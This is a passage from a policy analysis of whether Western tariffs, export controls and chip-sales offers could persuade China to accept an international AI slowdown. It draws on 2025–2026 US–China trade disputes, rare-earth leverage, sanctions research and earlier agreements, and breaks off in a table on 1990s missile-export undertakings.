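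A willing China is by assumption close to accepting a slowdown, so these sums matter more. If Beijing already values a slowdown almost as much as its fallback, tariff relief worth 0.3 to 0.6 percent of output could close the gap. The relief would also be timely. Boursorama reports deflationary pressure, weak household spending and a 2026 growth target of 4.5 to 5 percent, the lowest in decades. Growth was 4.3 percent in the second quarter and 4.5 percent in the third, so even the smaller losses in the tariff table would matter for whether the government meets its target. The Straits Times' *China’s trade surplus soars past US$1 trillion as AI boom powers exports* (2026) reports that car sales within China have fallen for 12 months in a row, which pushes carmakers to look for customers abroad.

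However, a slowdown would reduce China's exports. Chips and computer parts account for about 40 percent of the growth in Chinese exports in 2026, according to Al Bayan's *الصين تسجل فائضاً تجارياً يتجاوز تريليون دولار في 10 أشهر* (2026). That is roughly $280 billion in ten months, equal to 70 percent of China's exports to the United States over the same period. David Qu of Bloomberg Economics warns in Világgazdaság's *Kína olyat művelt a világpiacon* (2026) that slower American spending on data centres could hurt Chinese exports badly.

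A cap on data-centre capacity, as Continuations proposes, would deliberately cause that slower spending. China would lose less than the sales figures imply, because much of this trade consists of assembling imported parts, according to economists at Goldman Sachs. If a cap reversed half of the $280 billion and half of the lost sales were Chinese income, China would lose about 0.4 percent of its output a year, roughly what it would gain if Washington dropped the forced-labour tariff. The West might then have to offer tariff relief just to make up for the lost exports. Amodei's waiting periods between models would probably cost China much less, since companies could keep building data centres to serve their users.

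### Whether the lever is already in use

The administration's November tariff proposal is meant to change China's industrial policy and, as lawyers at several firms note, to replace the tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down. Neither aim concerns AI, so Beijing may expect the 20 percent tariff whether or not it signs an AI agreement. In that case, the tariff gives it no reason to sign.

Washington has also promised to limit its tariffs. A US official told Business Standard (*US proposes new tariffs on 14 trading partners, including India and China*) that the proposal stays within the trade truce's 20 percent cap on second-term tariffs, and that Washington does not expect retaliation. Raising the rate to 40 percent would break that cap. The truce ends on 10 January 2027, 15 days before USTR's hearings begin, so whether it is renewed could determine how far Washington can raise tariffs.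 China's commerce ministry responded to the proposal by reserving the right to take "necessary measures", according to VOA (2026).

Some tariff relief is already committed to other trade negotiations. The United States and China plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction through a body called the Board of Trade, and Beijing has said that larger purchases of American farm goods depend on those cuts. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), described the American aim as "de-risk, not to decouple". That aim makes a threat to close the American market hard to believe, but it also supports the assurance that Chinese goods will keep their access if Beijing cooperates.

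Washington can still offer China considerable tariff relief. The relief planned so far covers about 6 percent of a year's Chinese exports to the United States, and the older 25 percent tariffs remain almost entirely in place. If the November proposal takes effect, it will add another tariff that Washington could later remove. But Chinese negotiators may refuse to make concessions in return for lifting a tariff imposed during the talks, and they could demand that Washington drop it before they discuss AI.

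### What Europe would add

The EU buys more from China than the United States does, and China's surplus with the EU was $310.7 billion in the first ten months of 2026, compared with $266.5 billion with the United States. Europe also has more room to raise tariffs. Its ordinary tariffs are low, and its special measures apply to only a small part of China's exports, as Nguyen Hoang Nam of Capital Economics says in Daily Sabah's *China trade surplus tops $1 trillion for second straight year* (2026). If European tariffs on Chinese goods average 5 percent, raising them by 10 percentage points would reduce China's output by 0.4 to 0.7 percent, by the method used for the American tariffs. The same increase in the United States would reduce it by 0.2 to 0.4 percent.

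Joint action by the United States and Europe would also have a larger effect than the sum of each acting alone. In 2025, Chinese exporters made up for lost American sales partly by selling in Europe. If both markets closed at once, exporters would have to sell those goods to poorer countries or to Chinese households that are already cutting back on spending.

Europe could use up this leverage on its own trade aims before applying it to AI. Malay Mail's *EU Chamber warns China’s growing trade surplus could prompt stronger EU measures* (2025) reports that Emmanuel Macron said in December 2025 that Europe would consider tariffs if China did not address the trade imbalance. European leaders have since called for more restrictions. A European government that wants to save its car industry may keep a tariff even if China slows its AI laboratories.

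The United States is also making cooperation with Europe harder. Its overcapacity proposal includes a 15 percent tariff on the EU, which could rise to 20 percent. In *Comments to USTR Regarding Section 301 Investigations*, Balbontin (2026) warned in April that investigating 16 economies at once would dilute the pressure on China. The problem for an AI agreement is more direct, because the United States would be asking the EU to risk Chinese retaliation while taxing European exports.

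## What happened when each side used its economic leverage, 2025–2026

Export figures show how much China could lose if a market closed, but not whether that loss would change its policy. Between April 2025 and November 2026, the US, Chinese and Dutch governments all restricted trade or technology in disputes that tested this. Most of the disputes ended in a settlement within about seven weeks.

| First move | Response | Outcome | Time taken |
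|---|---|---|---|
| US tariffs on Chinese goods, 2 April 2025 | Matching tariffs, and licences for rare earths | Both cut tariffs by 115 percentage points, 12 May | 40 days |
| US restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip, 9 April 2025 | Pressure through rare earths | Washington promises licences, 14 July | 96 days |
| US halt to sales of chip-design software, late May 2025 | Faster rare-earth licences after talks in London | Washington allows sales again, early July | About 5 weeks |
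| US rule on affiliates of listed firms, 29 September 2025 | Wider rare-earth controls, 9 October | Each side suspends its measure for a year, 30 October | 31 days |
| Dutch order over the chipmaker Nexperia, 30 September 2025 | Ban on exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants | The Hague suspends its order, 19 November | 50 days |
| US rule on overseas data centres, 16 November 2026 | Threat of countermeasures | None by early December | Unsettled |

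### Tariffs against magnets, April to June 2025

On 2 April 2025 Donald Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, which he hoped would shrink the US trade deficit and bring factories home. He put a new 34 percent tariff on Chinese goods, on top of the 20 percent he had added earlier that year over the fentanyl trade. China matched the 34 percent two days later. By 11 April the new American tariffs had reached 145 percent and the Chinese ones 125 percent, high enough to stop most trade between the two countries.

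China's more effective measure was to require government licences, from 4 April, for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. These metals make small magnets very strong, and makers of cars, missiles and wind turbines depend on such magnets. Officials approved applications slowly, and factories soon ran short. Ford shut a plant in Chicago for a week in May. The requirement applied to exports to every country, so some European parts makers also stopped production lines, although the EU had not joined the American tariffs.

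After talks in Geneva, the two governments announced on 12 May that each would cut its tariffs by 115 percentage points for 90 days. This left new tariffs of 30 percent on Chinese goods and 10 percent on American ones. China also promised to suspend or remove the other countermeasures it had taken since 2 April. Washington gave up what amounted to an embargo and won no change in Chinese industrial policy, but it kept a higher tariff than China did. Magnets were only part of the reason Washington gave up the embargo, since American retailers were also warning of empty shelves.

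The deal began to fail the next day. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that licenses exports, warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world might break its rules. Beijing called the warning a breach of the truce, while Washington complained that China was still issuing magnet licences too slowly. In late May the United States told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens to stop selling chip-design software to China. At talks in London on 9 and 10 June, China agreed to speed up the licences, and Washington allowed software sales again in early July.

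The American research firm Rhodium Group, in *Back to the Future*, calls the software ban a "transactional" control, which Washington imposes in order to trade away. It contrasts this with "foundational" controls, such as those on chipmaking equipment, which Washington means to keep. Schelling thought every threat needs an assurance, and a transactional control carries one because Beijing can believe that Washington wants to lift it. The software ban seems to have worked for that reason, but it recovered only what Washington thought it had already won in Geneva. China kept the licence requirement and could slow magnet exports again.

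### One rule for another: the Busan truce

BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies that Americans may not supply without a licence. On 29 September 2025 it extended these restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. Washington presented the rule as closing a loophole and asked China for nothing in return.

China replied ten days later. It added five more rare earths to its controls. From December, it would also have required a licence for many goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. Officials would have decided case by case on supplies for advanced chips and for AI with potential military uses. The United States has long used similar rules to control foreign-made chips that rely on American technology, and Beijing was now claiming the same kind of authority over factories in Taiwan, South Korea and Europe.

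Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff from 1 November but never imposed it. He and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year and halved its fentanyl tariff to 10 percent, while China suspended its October controls for a year and agreed to buy more soybeans. China also paused its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It had imposed that ban in December 2024 in retaliation for Joe Biden's chip controls (The Straits Times, *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*, 2026).

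The same article credits Chinese export controls with helping make Washington back down. NDTV also reports that Xi used rare earths to push Trump away from three-digit tariffs and to block a rule that would have widened US sanctions. Both articles come from Bloomberg, so their agreement adds little, but the sequence of events supports them. Washington had defended the rule as necessary for national security, then gave it up 31 days after publishing it.

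Both sides kept most of their older restrictions. The American controls on advanced chips, which date from 2022, remained in place after Busan. So did China's licence requirement of April 2025, which *Seltene Erden* (2026), a German investors' article, describes as still in force. The restrictions that governments were willing to trade were a few weeks old, and companies and officials had not yet organised themselves around them. Loosening the main American chip controls as part of an AI agreement would be a concession that none of these settlements included.

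The United States and China have had to repair the Busan truce repeatedly. In September 2026 they agreed to extend it by two months (The Straits Times, *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks*, 2026). They formalised the extension on 9 November, and the truce now runs until 10 January 2027 (Fitzgerald, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, 2026). *US-China-Handelsfrieden* (2026) lists measures China could bring back after that date, including the October rare-earth controls, an extra 24 percent tariff on American goods, special port fees, and sanctions on 27 American companies.

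### Nexperia: the European case

Nexperia, a Dutch company, makes simple chips that cost a few cents each and go into cars by the hundred. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, has been on the US Entity List since December 2024, so the American affiliates rule would have covered Nexperia too. The day after Washington published that rule, the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 emergency law to give himself the power to block Nexperia's decisions, because he feared that its Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. An Amsterdam court suspended the executive soon afterwards.

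On 4 October China barred Nexperia's Chinese plants from exporting. The company makes most of its wafers in Europe but sends about 70 percent of them to southern China, where workers cut and package the chips. Carmakers could not quickly approve substitutes, and Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico. After the Busan meeting, Beijing began to exempt chips for civilian use, and the Dutch government suspended its order on Nexperia on 19 November.

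The court's suspension of the chief executive stayed in place, so the Dutch government did not lose everything. But the dispute showed that even packaging, the least advanced step in making a chip, can be a chokepoint. The Netherlands controls ASML's exports but did not publicly threaten to withhold lithography machines or maintenance, and the EU did not open a case under its Anti-Coercion Instrument. Relief for European carmakers came largely from a deal between Washington and Beijing.

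The EU has done somewhat better in slower disputes. In June 2025 it barred Chinese medical device makers from large public contracts, and within weeks China barred European makers from its own. After the EU put duties on Chinese electric cars, China put duties on European brandy. Neither reply made the EU withdraw its measure. China's pressure was much weaker when it could only take away sales than when it could stop factories, and the same may well be true of European and American pressure on China.

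### The chips that Beijing did not take

Governments restricted trade in the tariff and rare-earth disputes, but Washington also offered to allow sales to China of two Nvidia AI chips, the H20 and H200. Nvidia had reduced the H20's arithmetic speed to comply with US rules but kept its fast memory, so the chip is well suited to running trained models. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. On 14 July Nvidia announced that Washington had promised to grant the licences.

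American officials disagreed about whether they had traded chips for rare earths. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Senate after the London talks that they had not, according to Rhodium Group. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later suggested that they had. If Lutnick was right, China had already used rare earths to get chips, and it might expect to do so again without accepting any limit on AI.

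Chinese officials discouraged companies from ordering Nvidia's H20, and at the end of July 2025 the country's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible security flaws in the chip. In December Trump went further and approved sales to China of the H200, which is fast enough for serious training work. The rule that followed (Federal Register, 2026) capped shipments of each type of chip to China at half the number the maker had sold to American users. It also required a US laboratory to test samples from every batch and buyers to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely.

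Washington also wanted a share of the revenue from AI chip sales to China, and Nvidia had agreed to hand over 15 percent, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes a 25 percent tariff on H200s, which had to pass through the United States on their way from the factory in Taiwan to China.

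Nvidia shipped its first H200s to China in about August 2026, more than eight months after Trump approved the sales. Even then, it forecast no data-centre revenue from the country (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). In the quarter that ended on 25 October, it sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips there, about 2 percent of its total revenue. It then stopped shipping them, and Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, gave no reason. Sales could resume under Jensen Huang, a leading opponent of chip controls, who returned as chief executive on 23 November with Trump's help.

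A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne cited sources who said that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and that about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. At an assumed price of $27,000 per chip, Nvidia's $2.4 billion corresponds to about 89,000 chips. That fits the reported 10,000 per company, since Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, which would make 100,000 chips in total.

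The Hong Kong figure of 600,000 chips is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At the same price, those chips would cost about $16 billion, nearly seven times the company's reported sales for the quarter. Nvidia may not have counted them as sold, or the figure may be too high. If the figure is right, Beijing was holding back about as much compute as smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate, and more than half of what Chinese factories will make in 2026.

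One explanation for this refusal is that Beijing wants to protect demand for Huawei's chips. Another, from Rhodium Group, is that investing in domestic chips strengthens Beijing's bargaining position. In 2025 the Trump administration argued for letting Nvidia sell chips good enough to compete with Huawei's best. Under such a policy, every improvement in Chinese chips leads Washington to allow sales of better American ones, so Beijing gets better chips from both countries.

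Chinese officials may also doubt that the supply would last. Within 20 months, Washington had blocked the H20, released it and approved the H200, after which Nvidia stopped shipping. A data-centre operator who expects another reversal will value any American chip less, however fast it is. Beijing may instead be holding out for better terms. Nvidia's Blackwell chips remain off limits, and accepting the H200 too eagerly would reveal how badly China needs compute.

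Chinese developers still want foreign chips. They were renting them abroad and buying smuggled ones while the H200s sat in Hong Kong. But the government values chips differently than the companies do, and the government would decide in an AI negotiation. An offer of one million H200s could therefore be worth little to Beijing, even though they would add 70 percent to a year's growth in Chinese compute if it took them all. To interest Beijing, Washington might have to promise a supply that it could not easily cut off, or include chipmaking equipment, and either would weaken the US position later.

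### The data-centre rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the US government acted against the overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent chips they cannot import. The rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

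The BIS rule on remote access covers data centres anywhere in the world that give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing from advanced US-controlled chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s or H200s. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a US licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre above the threshold, and an operator needs one if it later uses existing chips to give Chinese companies that much computing. Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies.

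At full speed, 750 H100s would take about 15 days to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the largest that the MIRI draft treaty would permit. They would take about two months to match the compute used to train DeepSeek's R1. The rule therefore leaves room for small projects and restricts large ones. Tencent's deal in Japan covers about 34,500 H100-equivalents, 46 times the rule's threshold of 750.

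Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts computing that a company uses only to recommend products or content. Chinese companies may also keep using data centres inside the United States, where the US government can monitor and disconnect them.

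Strict enforcement would hurt China's AI developers. The Institute for Progress had forecast that rented overseas capacity would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, according to NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*. That would add nearly 50 percent to the compute from all other sources, somewhat less than King's separate estimate of 60 percent or more. Shares in the Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by 6 to 7 percent the next day, while shares in the chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9 percent because investors expected more demand for Chinese chips.

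China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November if Washington went ahead, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports. In the same statement, the ministry asked for talks, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Beijing could have carried out its threat by letting the pause on its minerals ban expire as scheduled on 27 November, which would have brought the ban back.

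China extended its pause on some export controls on 24 November 2026, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and the pause now runs until 27 January 2027. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) confirms that the export ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials remains suspended, as are the stricter checks on graphite. Exporters still need ordinary licences and may not supply the US military, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund points out in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

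Beijing may have held back because it values the truce more than access to rented chips. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, told NDTV that Chinese officials blame divisions inside the administration for the new curbs and see Trump as their best hope of preventing more. Retaliation would weaken the person they are counting on. Beijing may also be waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule, since operators have until February to get licences. A two-month extension lets Beijing keep the option of retaliating while giving up little.

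On 30 November China announced a smaller restriction, requiring licences to export certain legged and humanoid robots from 29 December. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) calls this a tit-for-tat response to America's July limits on foreign robots and notes that Chinese companies made 97 percent of the humanoid robots shipped in the first three quarters of 2026. Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026) gives the official explanation, which is that such robots have military uses. Neither article links the controls to the data-centre rule, so the controls are weak evidence that China has begun to carry out its November threat.

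The rule may also have made American promises less believable. NDTV Profit describes a tacit bargain behind the truce, in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept minerals flowing. Beijing regards the rule as a breach of that bargain, while Washington regards it as closing a loophole. American officials complain in turn that magnets are arriving more slowly than China promised. No agreed text settles either dispute, so each government can believe that only the other has broken the bargain. An AI agreement this vague would lead to similar disputes over what counts as a new model or data centre.

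### How far these results apply to an AI agreement

No government in these disputes asked another to limit its AI development. The United States tried to hold China back through chip controls, but it never offered to remove them if Chinese laboratories slowed down. China demanded an end to tariffs and technology restrictions. The disputes therefore show how both governments behave under economic pressure, but not what either would accept in return for slowing AI development.

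The concessions were also easy to reverse. A government that suspends a tariff or an export ban can restore it within days and be roughly where it started, but a laboratory that pauses for a year cannot recover the lost time if its rival has cheated. Compliance was easier to observe because customs records show fairly soon whether magnets are being shipped, while a hidden training run could escape notice for months. Both differences make an AI agreement harder to reach than the truce, even if each side faced as much economic pressure as it did then.

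The record on speed is more encouraging. In Gan's model, the response to cheating has to come within months, but a new Section 301 tariff could take a year. Export controls are much faster. Washington restricted the H20 with a letter, and China's rare-earth licensing began on the day Beijing announced it. If China broke an AI agreement, the United States could stop chip or software sales almost immediately. China could stop magnet sales just as quickly if the United States cheated.

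The truce also shows that short, renewable suspensions can work, since neither side has to trust the other for more than a few months. An AI agreement could cover mineral licences and tariff relief in the same way, continuing both only while inspectors report compliance. The drawback is that several deadlines can fall close together, so a dispute over one arrangement could bring down the others. In 2027, the truce ends on 10 January, the minerals pause on 27 January and the grace period for data centres on 17 February.

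Dependence on a rival can also deter a government from making threats at all, and a record of open confrontations misses those cases. NDTV reported in September 2026 that the administration had held back from harsher action against chip smuggling in Southeast Asia and had declined to sanction Chinese companies that copied American models through distillation. It gave Chinese control of rare earths as the main reason Washington had to be careful. The data-centre rule shows that such caution has limits.

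### China's counter-leverage and how long it would last

China's strongest leverage comes from cheap materials that expensive production can't run without. In the following table, the shares for gallium, graphite and antimony are US Geological Survey estimates for 2025, and those for rare earths come from the International Energy Agency. The last column is a rough estimate of how long the United States and its allies would need to cover their essential uses, based on planned projects and how long such plants usually take to build.

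| Material | Main uses | China's share of world output | Time to cover essential uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Radar, fast electronics, some chips | 99% of primary low-purity metal | 2–4 years |
| Natural graphite | Batteries | About 80% | 3–5 years |
| Antimony | Ammunition, flame retardants | 36% of mined metal | 2–3 years |
| Rare earths for magnets | Motors, missiles, turbines | About 60% of mining, 91% of refining | 3–5 years |
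| Sintered permanent magnets | Motors, missiles, turbines | About 94% | 2–4 years |

These shares can be misleading, as in the case of gallium. Refiners recover it in small amounts while processing aluminium ore, and countries outside China need so little that a few new installations could supply them. In a 2024 study, the US Geological Survey estimated that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium would cost the United States about $3.4 billion, or roughly 0.01 percent of its economic output. A ban would hurt particular weapons and chip programmes far more than the economy as a whole.

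Magnets are the more serious problem. *Seltene Erden* cites estimates that the United States needed about 48,000 tonnes of the most common rare-earth magnets in 2025 and made about 300 tonnes. *US-China-Handelsfrieden* reports that China exported a record 41,892 tonnes of magnets in the first eight months of 2026, but only 9.6 percent went to the United States, the lowest share on record. At that rate, the United States would receive about 6,000 tonnes a year directly from China, an eighth of its demand.

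Most of the rest probably reaches Americans through other countries or inside finished motors and machines. If so, a ban on direct sales to the United States would not affect most of the magnets Americans use. China's October 2025 controls would have also covered goods that foreign factories make with Chinese rare earths, which helps explain why Washington gave up its affiliates rule so quickly.

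Trump said in November 2026 that the United States would have everything it needs in ten months. To meet its own demand for magnets by then, it would have to multiply its 2025 output by 160. MP Materials, which owns the only active American rare-earth mine, plans to start a new plant in 2028 and eventually raise its capacity to 10,000 tonnes a year, about a fifth of demand. If American capacity reached that level in 2028 and then doubled every year, it would match demand in late 2030 or 2031.

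Essential users could be safe sooner. If the armed forces and other critical buyers need a tenth of the total, or about 4,800 tonnes, American plants might supply them by 2028 or 2029, as long as they can get enough refined metal from outside China. From January 2027, a US law bars Chinese magnets from American weapons, which guarantees these plants some customers. But China can slow the plants' progress by controlling refining technology or by selling cheaply enough to bankrupt new competitors. US agencies warned on 30 November that Beijing was trying to stop American companies from diversifying their suppliers.

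China's counter-leverage most closely tied to AI is its supply of data-centre components. Kyle Chan of Brookings told NDTV that the American AI boom relies on many Chinese components, though he gave no figures. Chinese companies are major suppliers of batteries for backup power, electrical equipment, circuit boards and the optical devices that carry data between racks of chips. Most of these have alternative suppliers, but many of those suppliers already have long waiting lists, so replacing Chinese products could take one to three years.

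Beijing could withhold these components and slow the growth of American compute without any agreement. It has not done so, and it would be costly for China, because chips and computer parts supplied about 40 percent of the growth in Chinese exports in 2026. The option still matters for a slowdown agreement because, if China feared American superintelligence, it could use it to press for American restraint, much as Washington uses chip controls to hold back Chinese laboratories.

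Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong told NDTV Profit that China wants to end its dependence on the United States within two to three years. Epoch AI's estimates for memory and lithography suggest that this will take until at least 2030. If the West secures its essential minerals by about 2029 and Chinese chips are still well behind, Western threats will be most credible around the end of the decade, when Chinese retaliation would do less harm and China would still need foreign chips. Chinese leaders can see this, which gives them a reason to settle terms earlier, while their control of magnets still gives them leverage.

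## Sanctions data and past agreements that China or rival powers joined

The confrontations of 2025 and 2026 were few, and none concerned limits on a government's own strategic programme. Researchers have compiled much longer records of economic pressure, starting with the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War. These records give a rough idea of how often such pressure works.

The best-known record of sanctions outcomes is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), which covers 174 cases that began between 1914 and 2000. It splits some cases by target, goal or phase, which gives 204 observations. It scores each observation from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning government got what it wanted, and again from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. An observation counts as a success if the product of the two scores is at least 9. A partly achieved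 goal therefore counts if sanctions contributed substantially (3 × 3), but a fully achieved one does not if they contributed only a little (4 × 2). By this test, 70 of the 204 observations, or 34 percent, were successes.

Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, rechecked the 40 successes that an earlier edition had found among 115 cases, and accepted only five. He argues that the direct or indirect use of force determined the outcome in 18 of the others. In eight he found no evidence that the target had made the concession, six were not economic sanctions by his definition, and three were indeterminate. By his count, sanctions succeeded in about 4 percent of cases.

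Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, replied that their study had asked whether sanctions contributed to an outcome, not whether they caused it. Pape (1998), in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*, defended his original findings. Elliott's question fits an agreement that China would join largely out of fear of catastrophe and partly because of Western pressure, while Pape's fits the stronger claim that pressure alone could make China sign. The National Academies' *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000) notes that optimists and sceptics both cite the 34 percent figure to support their views.

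Pape also distinguishes sanctions, which aim to change a policy, from economic warfare, which aims to weaken an opponent's military capacity. By these definitions, American chip controls are economic warfare, and would become sanctions only if Washington offered to lift them in return for a change in Chinese policy.

### Threats that governments never carry out

A list of imposed sanctions leaves out the threats that worked immediately. Suppose that governments threaten 100 targets and 40 give way. The governments then impose sanctions on the other 60, and 12 of those give way later. A researcher who counts only the imposed sanctions finds 12 successes in 60, or 20 percent. Counting the threats as well gives 52 successes in 100. This selection problem makes economic pressure look weaker than it is, because the list includes only targets that had already resisted a threat.

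*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers 1,412 cases. Governments imposed sanctions in 845 and only threatened them in the other 567. Not all of those threats worked, since some governments dropped the matter, and the researchers close a case when they find no further mention of sanctions for a year. Nearly half of all the cases are pure trade disputes, in which a target can often give way without losing much. One government's concession over steel quotas is little evidence of whether another would agree to limit its AI laboratories.

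*Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) used an earlier version of the dataset to test which conditions are associated with success. It covered 664 cases that included a threat, and in half of these the government never imposed sanctions. The researchers ran a statistical model for each of the 262,143 combinations of 18 possible explanations, to see which results held up when the model changed. Severe costs to the target and the involvement of an international institution were the two factors consistently associated with success for both threats and imposed sanctions.

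*Replication Data for: Success of Economic Sanctions Threats*, from the University of Amsterdam, finds that threats work better the more they would cost the target. Threats also do better relative to imposed sanctions when there is less uncertainty and when backing down would do the threatening government more political harm at home. That prospect of harm makes a threat more credible, but an American threat over AI would carry little of it, since Washington gave up its affiliates rule after 31 days in 2025 and suffered little political harm at home.

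Selection can also make pressure look more effective than it is, because neither dataset counts threats that governments considered but decided against, as Washington did over distillation in 2026. A dispute over AI would be one of the hard ones in which governments usually avoid making threats, so the average success rate of past threats probably overstates the chance that a threat over AI would work.

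### How an AI slowdown compares with past demands

The table shows sanctions' success rates under more and less favourable conditions. The first three rows come from Hufbauer and colleagues. The last row uses counts through 2014 that Hufbauer gives in *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, and covers only sanctions in which the United States took part.

| Condition | Favourable cases | Unfavourable cases | AI slowdown |
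|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the demand | Modest policy change: 51% | All other goals: 30% | Large, unless it stops at safety testing |
| Earlier relations | Cordial: 46% | Antagonistic: 19% | Neutral at best |
| Target's government | Democracy: 47% | Autocracy: 28% | Autocracy |
| Partners, since 1970 | With others: 44% | United States alone: 20% | Depends on Europe and Asia |

An AI slowdown falls on the unfavourable side of the first three conditions, and sanctions have rarely worked when unfavourable conditions occurred together. When a government demanded a major policy change, other than an end to a military campaign or a weaker military, sanctions succeeded in 9 percent of observations against autocracies and in none where relations had been antagonistic. These groups are small. Elliott, in *Economic Sanctions and US Power*, warns that the cases are hard to generalise from, and her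 team's statistical models account for less than a quarter of the variation in outcomes.

Friendly relations may matter less than the table suggests. Bapat and colleagues list some studies that found sanctions more effective against allies, and others that found them less effective or no different. The American success rate with partners is also hard to interpret because coalitions have often formed to restore democracy in small, poor countries, whose weakness may explain the success. Hufbauer warns that large coalitions can weaken sanctions to reach agreement, as he thinks the West did after Russia annexed Crimea.

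For chips, however, the case for joint action does not rest on these averages, because other governments control some of the key exports.

Sanctions have a worse record against great powers than on average. By a count of Hufbauer and colleagues' case tables, the United States took part in sanctions against the Soviet Union or China in 12 observations, and none succeeded. If each had a 19 percent chance of success, which is typical between antagonistic countries, all 12 would still fail about 8 percent of the time, so the record does not prove that China would never respond to pressure.

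Hufbauer and colleagues also estimate how much sanctions cost their targets. When governments demanded other major policy changes, successful sanctions cost the target an average of 5.5 percent of its national product, while failed ones cost 0.7 percent. These averages exclude Iraq, where the costs were far higher. Raising the American tariff on Chinese goods to 65 percent would cost China an estimated 0.5 to 0.9 percent of output, close to the average for failed sanctions. China's sales to the United States and the EU together support about 4.1 percent of its output. Even closing both markets might cost China less than the average for successful sanctions, though sanctions can succeed at below-average cost.

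Attempts to stop nuclear weapons programmes are the most similar cases. American threats in the mid-1970s persuaded South Korea and Taiwan to give up theirs, but both relied on the United States for protection. Sanctions did not stop India, Pakistan or North Korea. Hufbauer and colleagues conclude that withholding key components probably delayed these programmes by years, but that sanctions lost their force once leaders had made the bomb an overriding goal. If Chinese leaders come to see advanced AI in the same way, chip controls may slow its development in China without making an agreement more likely.

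These figures all describe governments that did not want to do what others demanded. A willing China would dispute only the terms, which moves the demand towards the modest end of the scale. The datasets also contain little information about offers. Morgan and colleagues found evidence of positive inducements in only about 3 percent of the cases they checked, and they caution that missing evidence does not mean nobody made an offer. Negotiated agreements are a better source on how promises and threats work together.

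### Six agreements

| Agreement | Demand | Main lever | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese undertakings on missile exports, 1992–2000 | Stop exporting missiles above a set range and payload | Sanctions and satellite launches | 10 to 22 months before each new dispute |
| Montreal Protocol, which China joined in 1991 | Phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | Trade bans on outsiders, and a fund | Still in force |
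| China's entry to the World Trade Organization, 2001 | Cut tariffs and open markets | Secure access to foreign markets | Still a member, with growing disputes |
| Phase One trade deal, 2020 | Buy $200 billion more from the United States in two years | Partial tariff relief | Purchases fell short from the first year |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Limit enrichment and admit inspectors | An end to sanctions | 28 months from taking effect to the American exit |
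| US–Soviet arms limits, 1972 | Cap missiles and missile defences on both sides | Each side's restraint | 14 years for missiles, 30 for defences |

Each of these agreements was chosen because it resembles the AI bargain in some way, and each reached a commitment. The list leaves out negotiations that produced nothing, so it makes agreement look easier than it is.

### Missile exports and satellite launches

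In the 1990s the United States offered China access to a commercial market in return for ending its exports of missile technology. The rules came from the Missile Technology Control Regime, which the United States, Canada, Japan and four Western European countries set up in 1987 to restrict exports of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. China was not a member, and Chinese companies were supplying Pakistan with short-range M-11 missiles.

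Washington's leverage came from the satellite business. Chinese rockets had launched American-built satellites commercially since 1990, and each satellite needed an American export licence. In June 1991 the United States imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies over the M-11 missile. The sanctions also blocked satellite exports, and three rounds of bargaining followed.

| Date | American concession | Chinese undertaking | Next dispute |
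|---|---|---|---|
| February–March 1992 | Lifted the 1991 sanctions | To observe the regime's guidelines | Sanctions on 11 Chinese entities, August 1993 |
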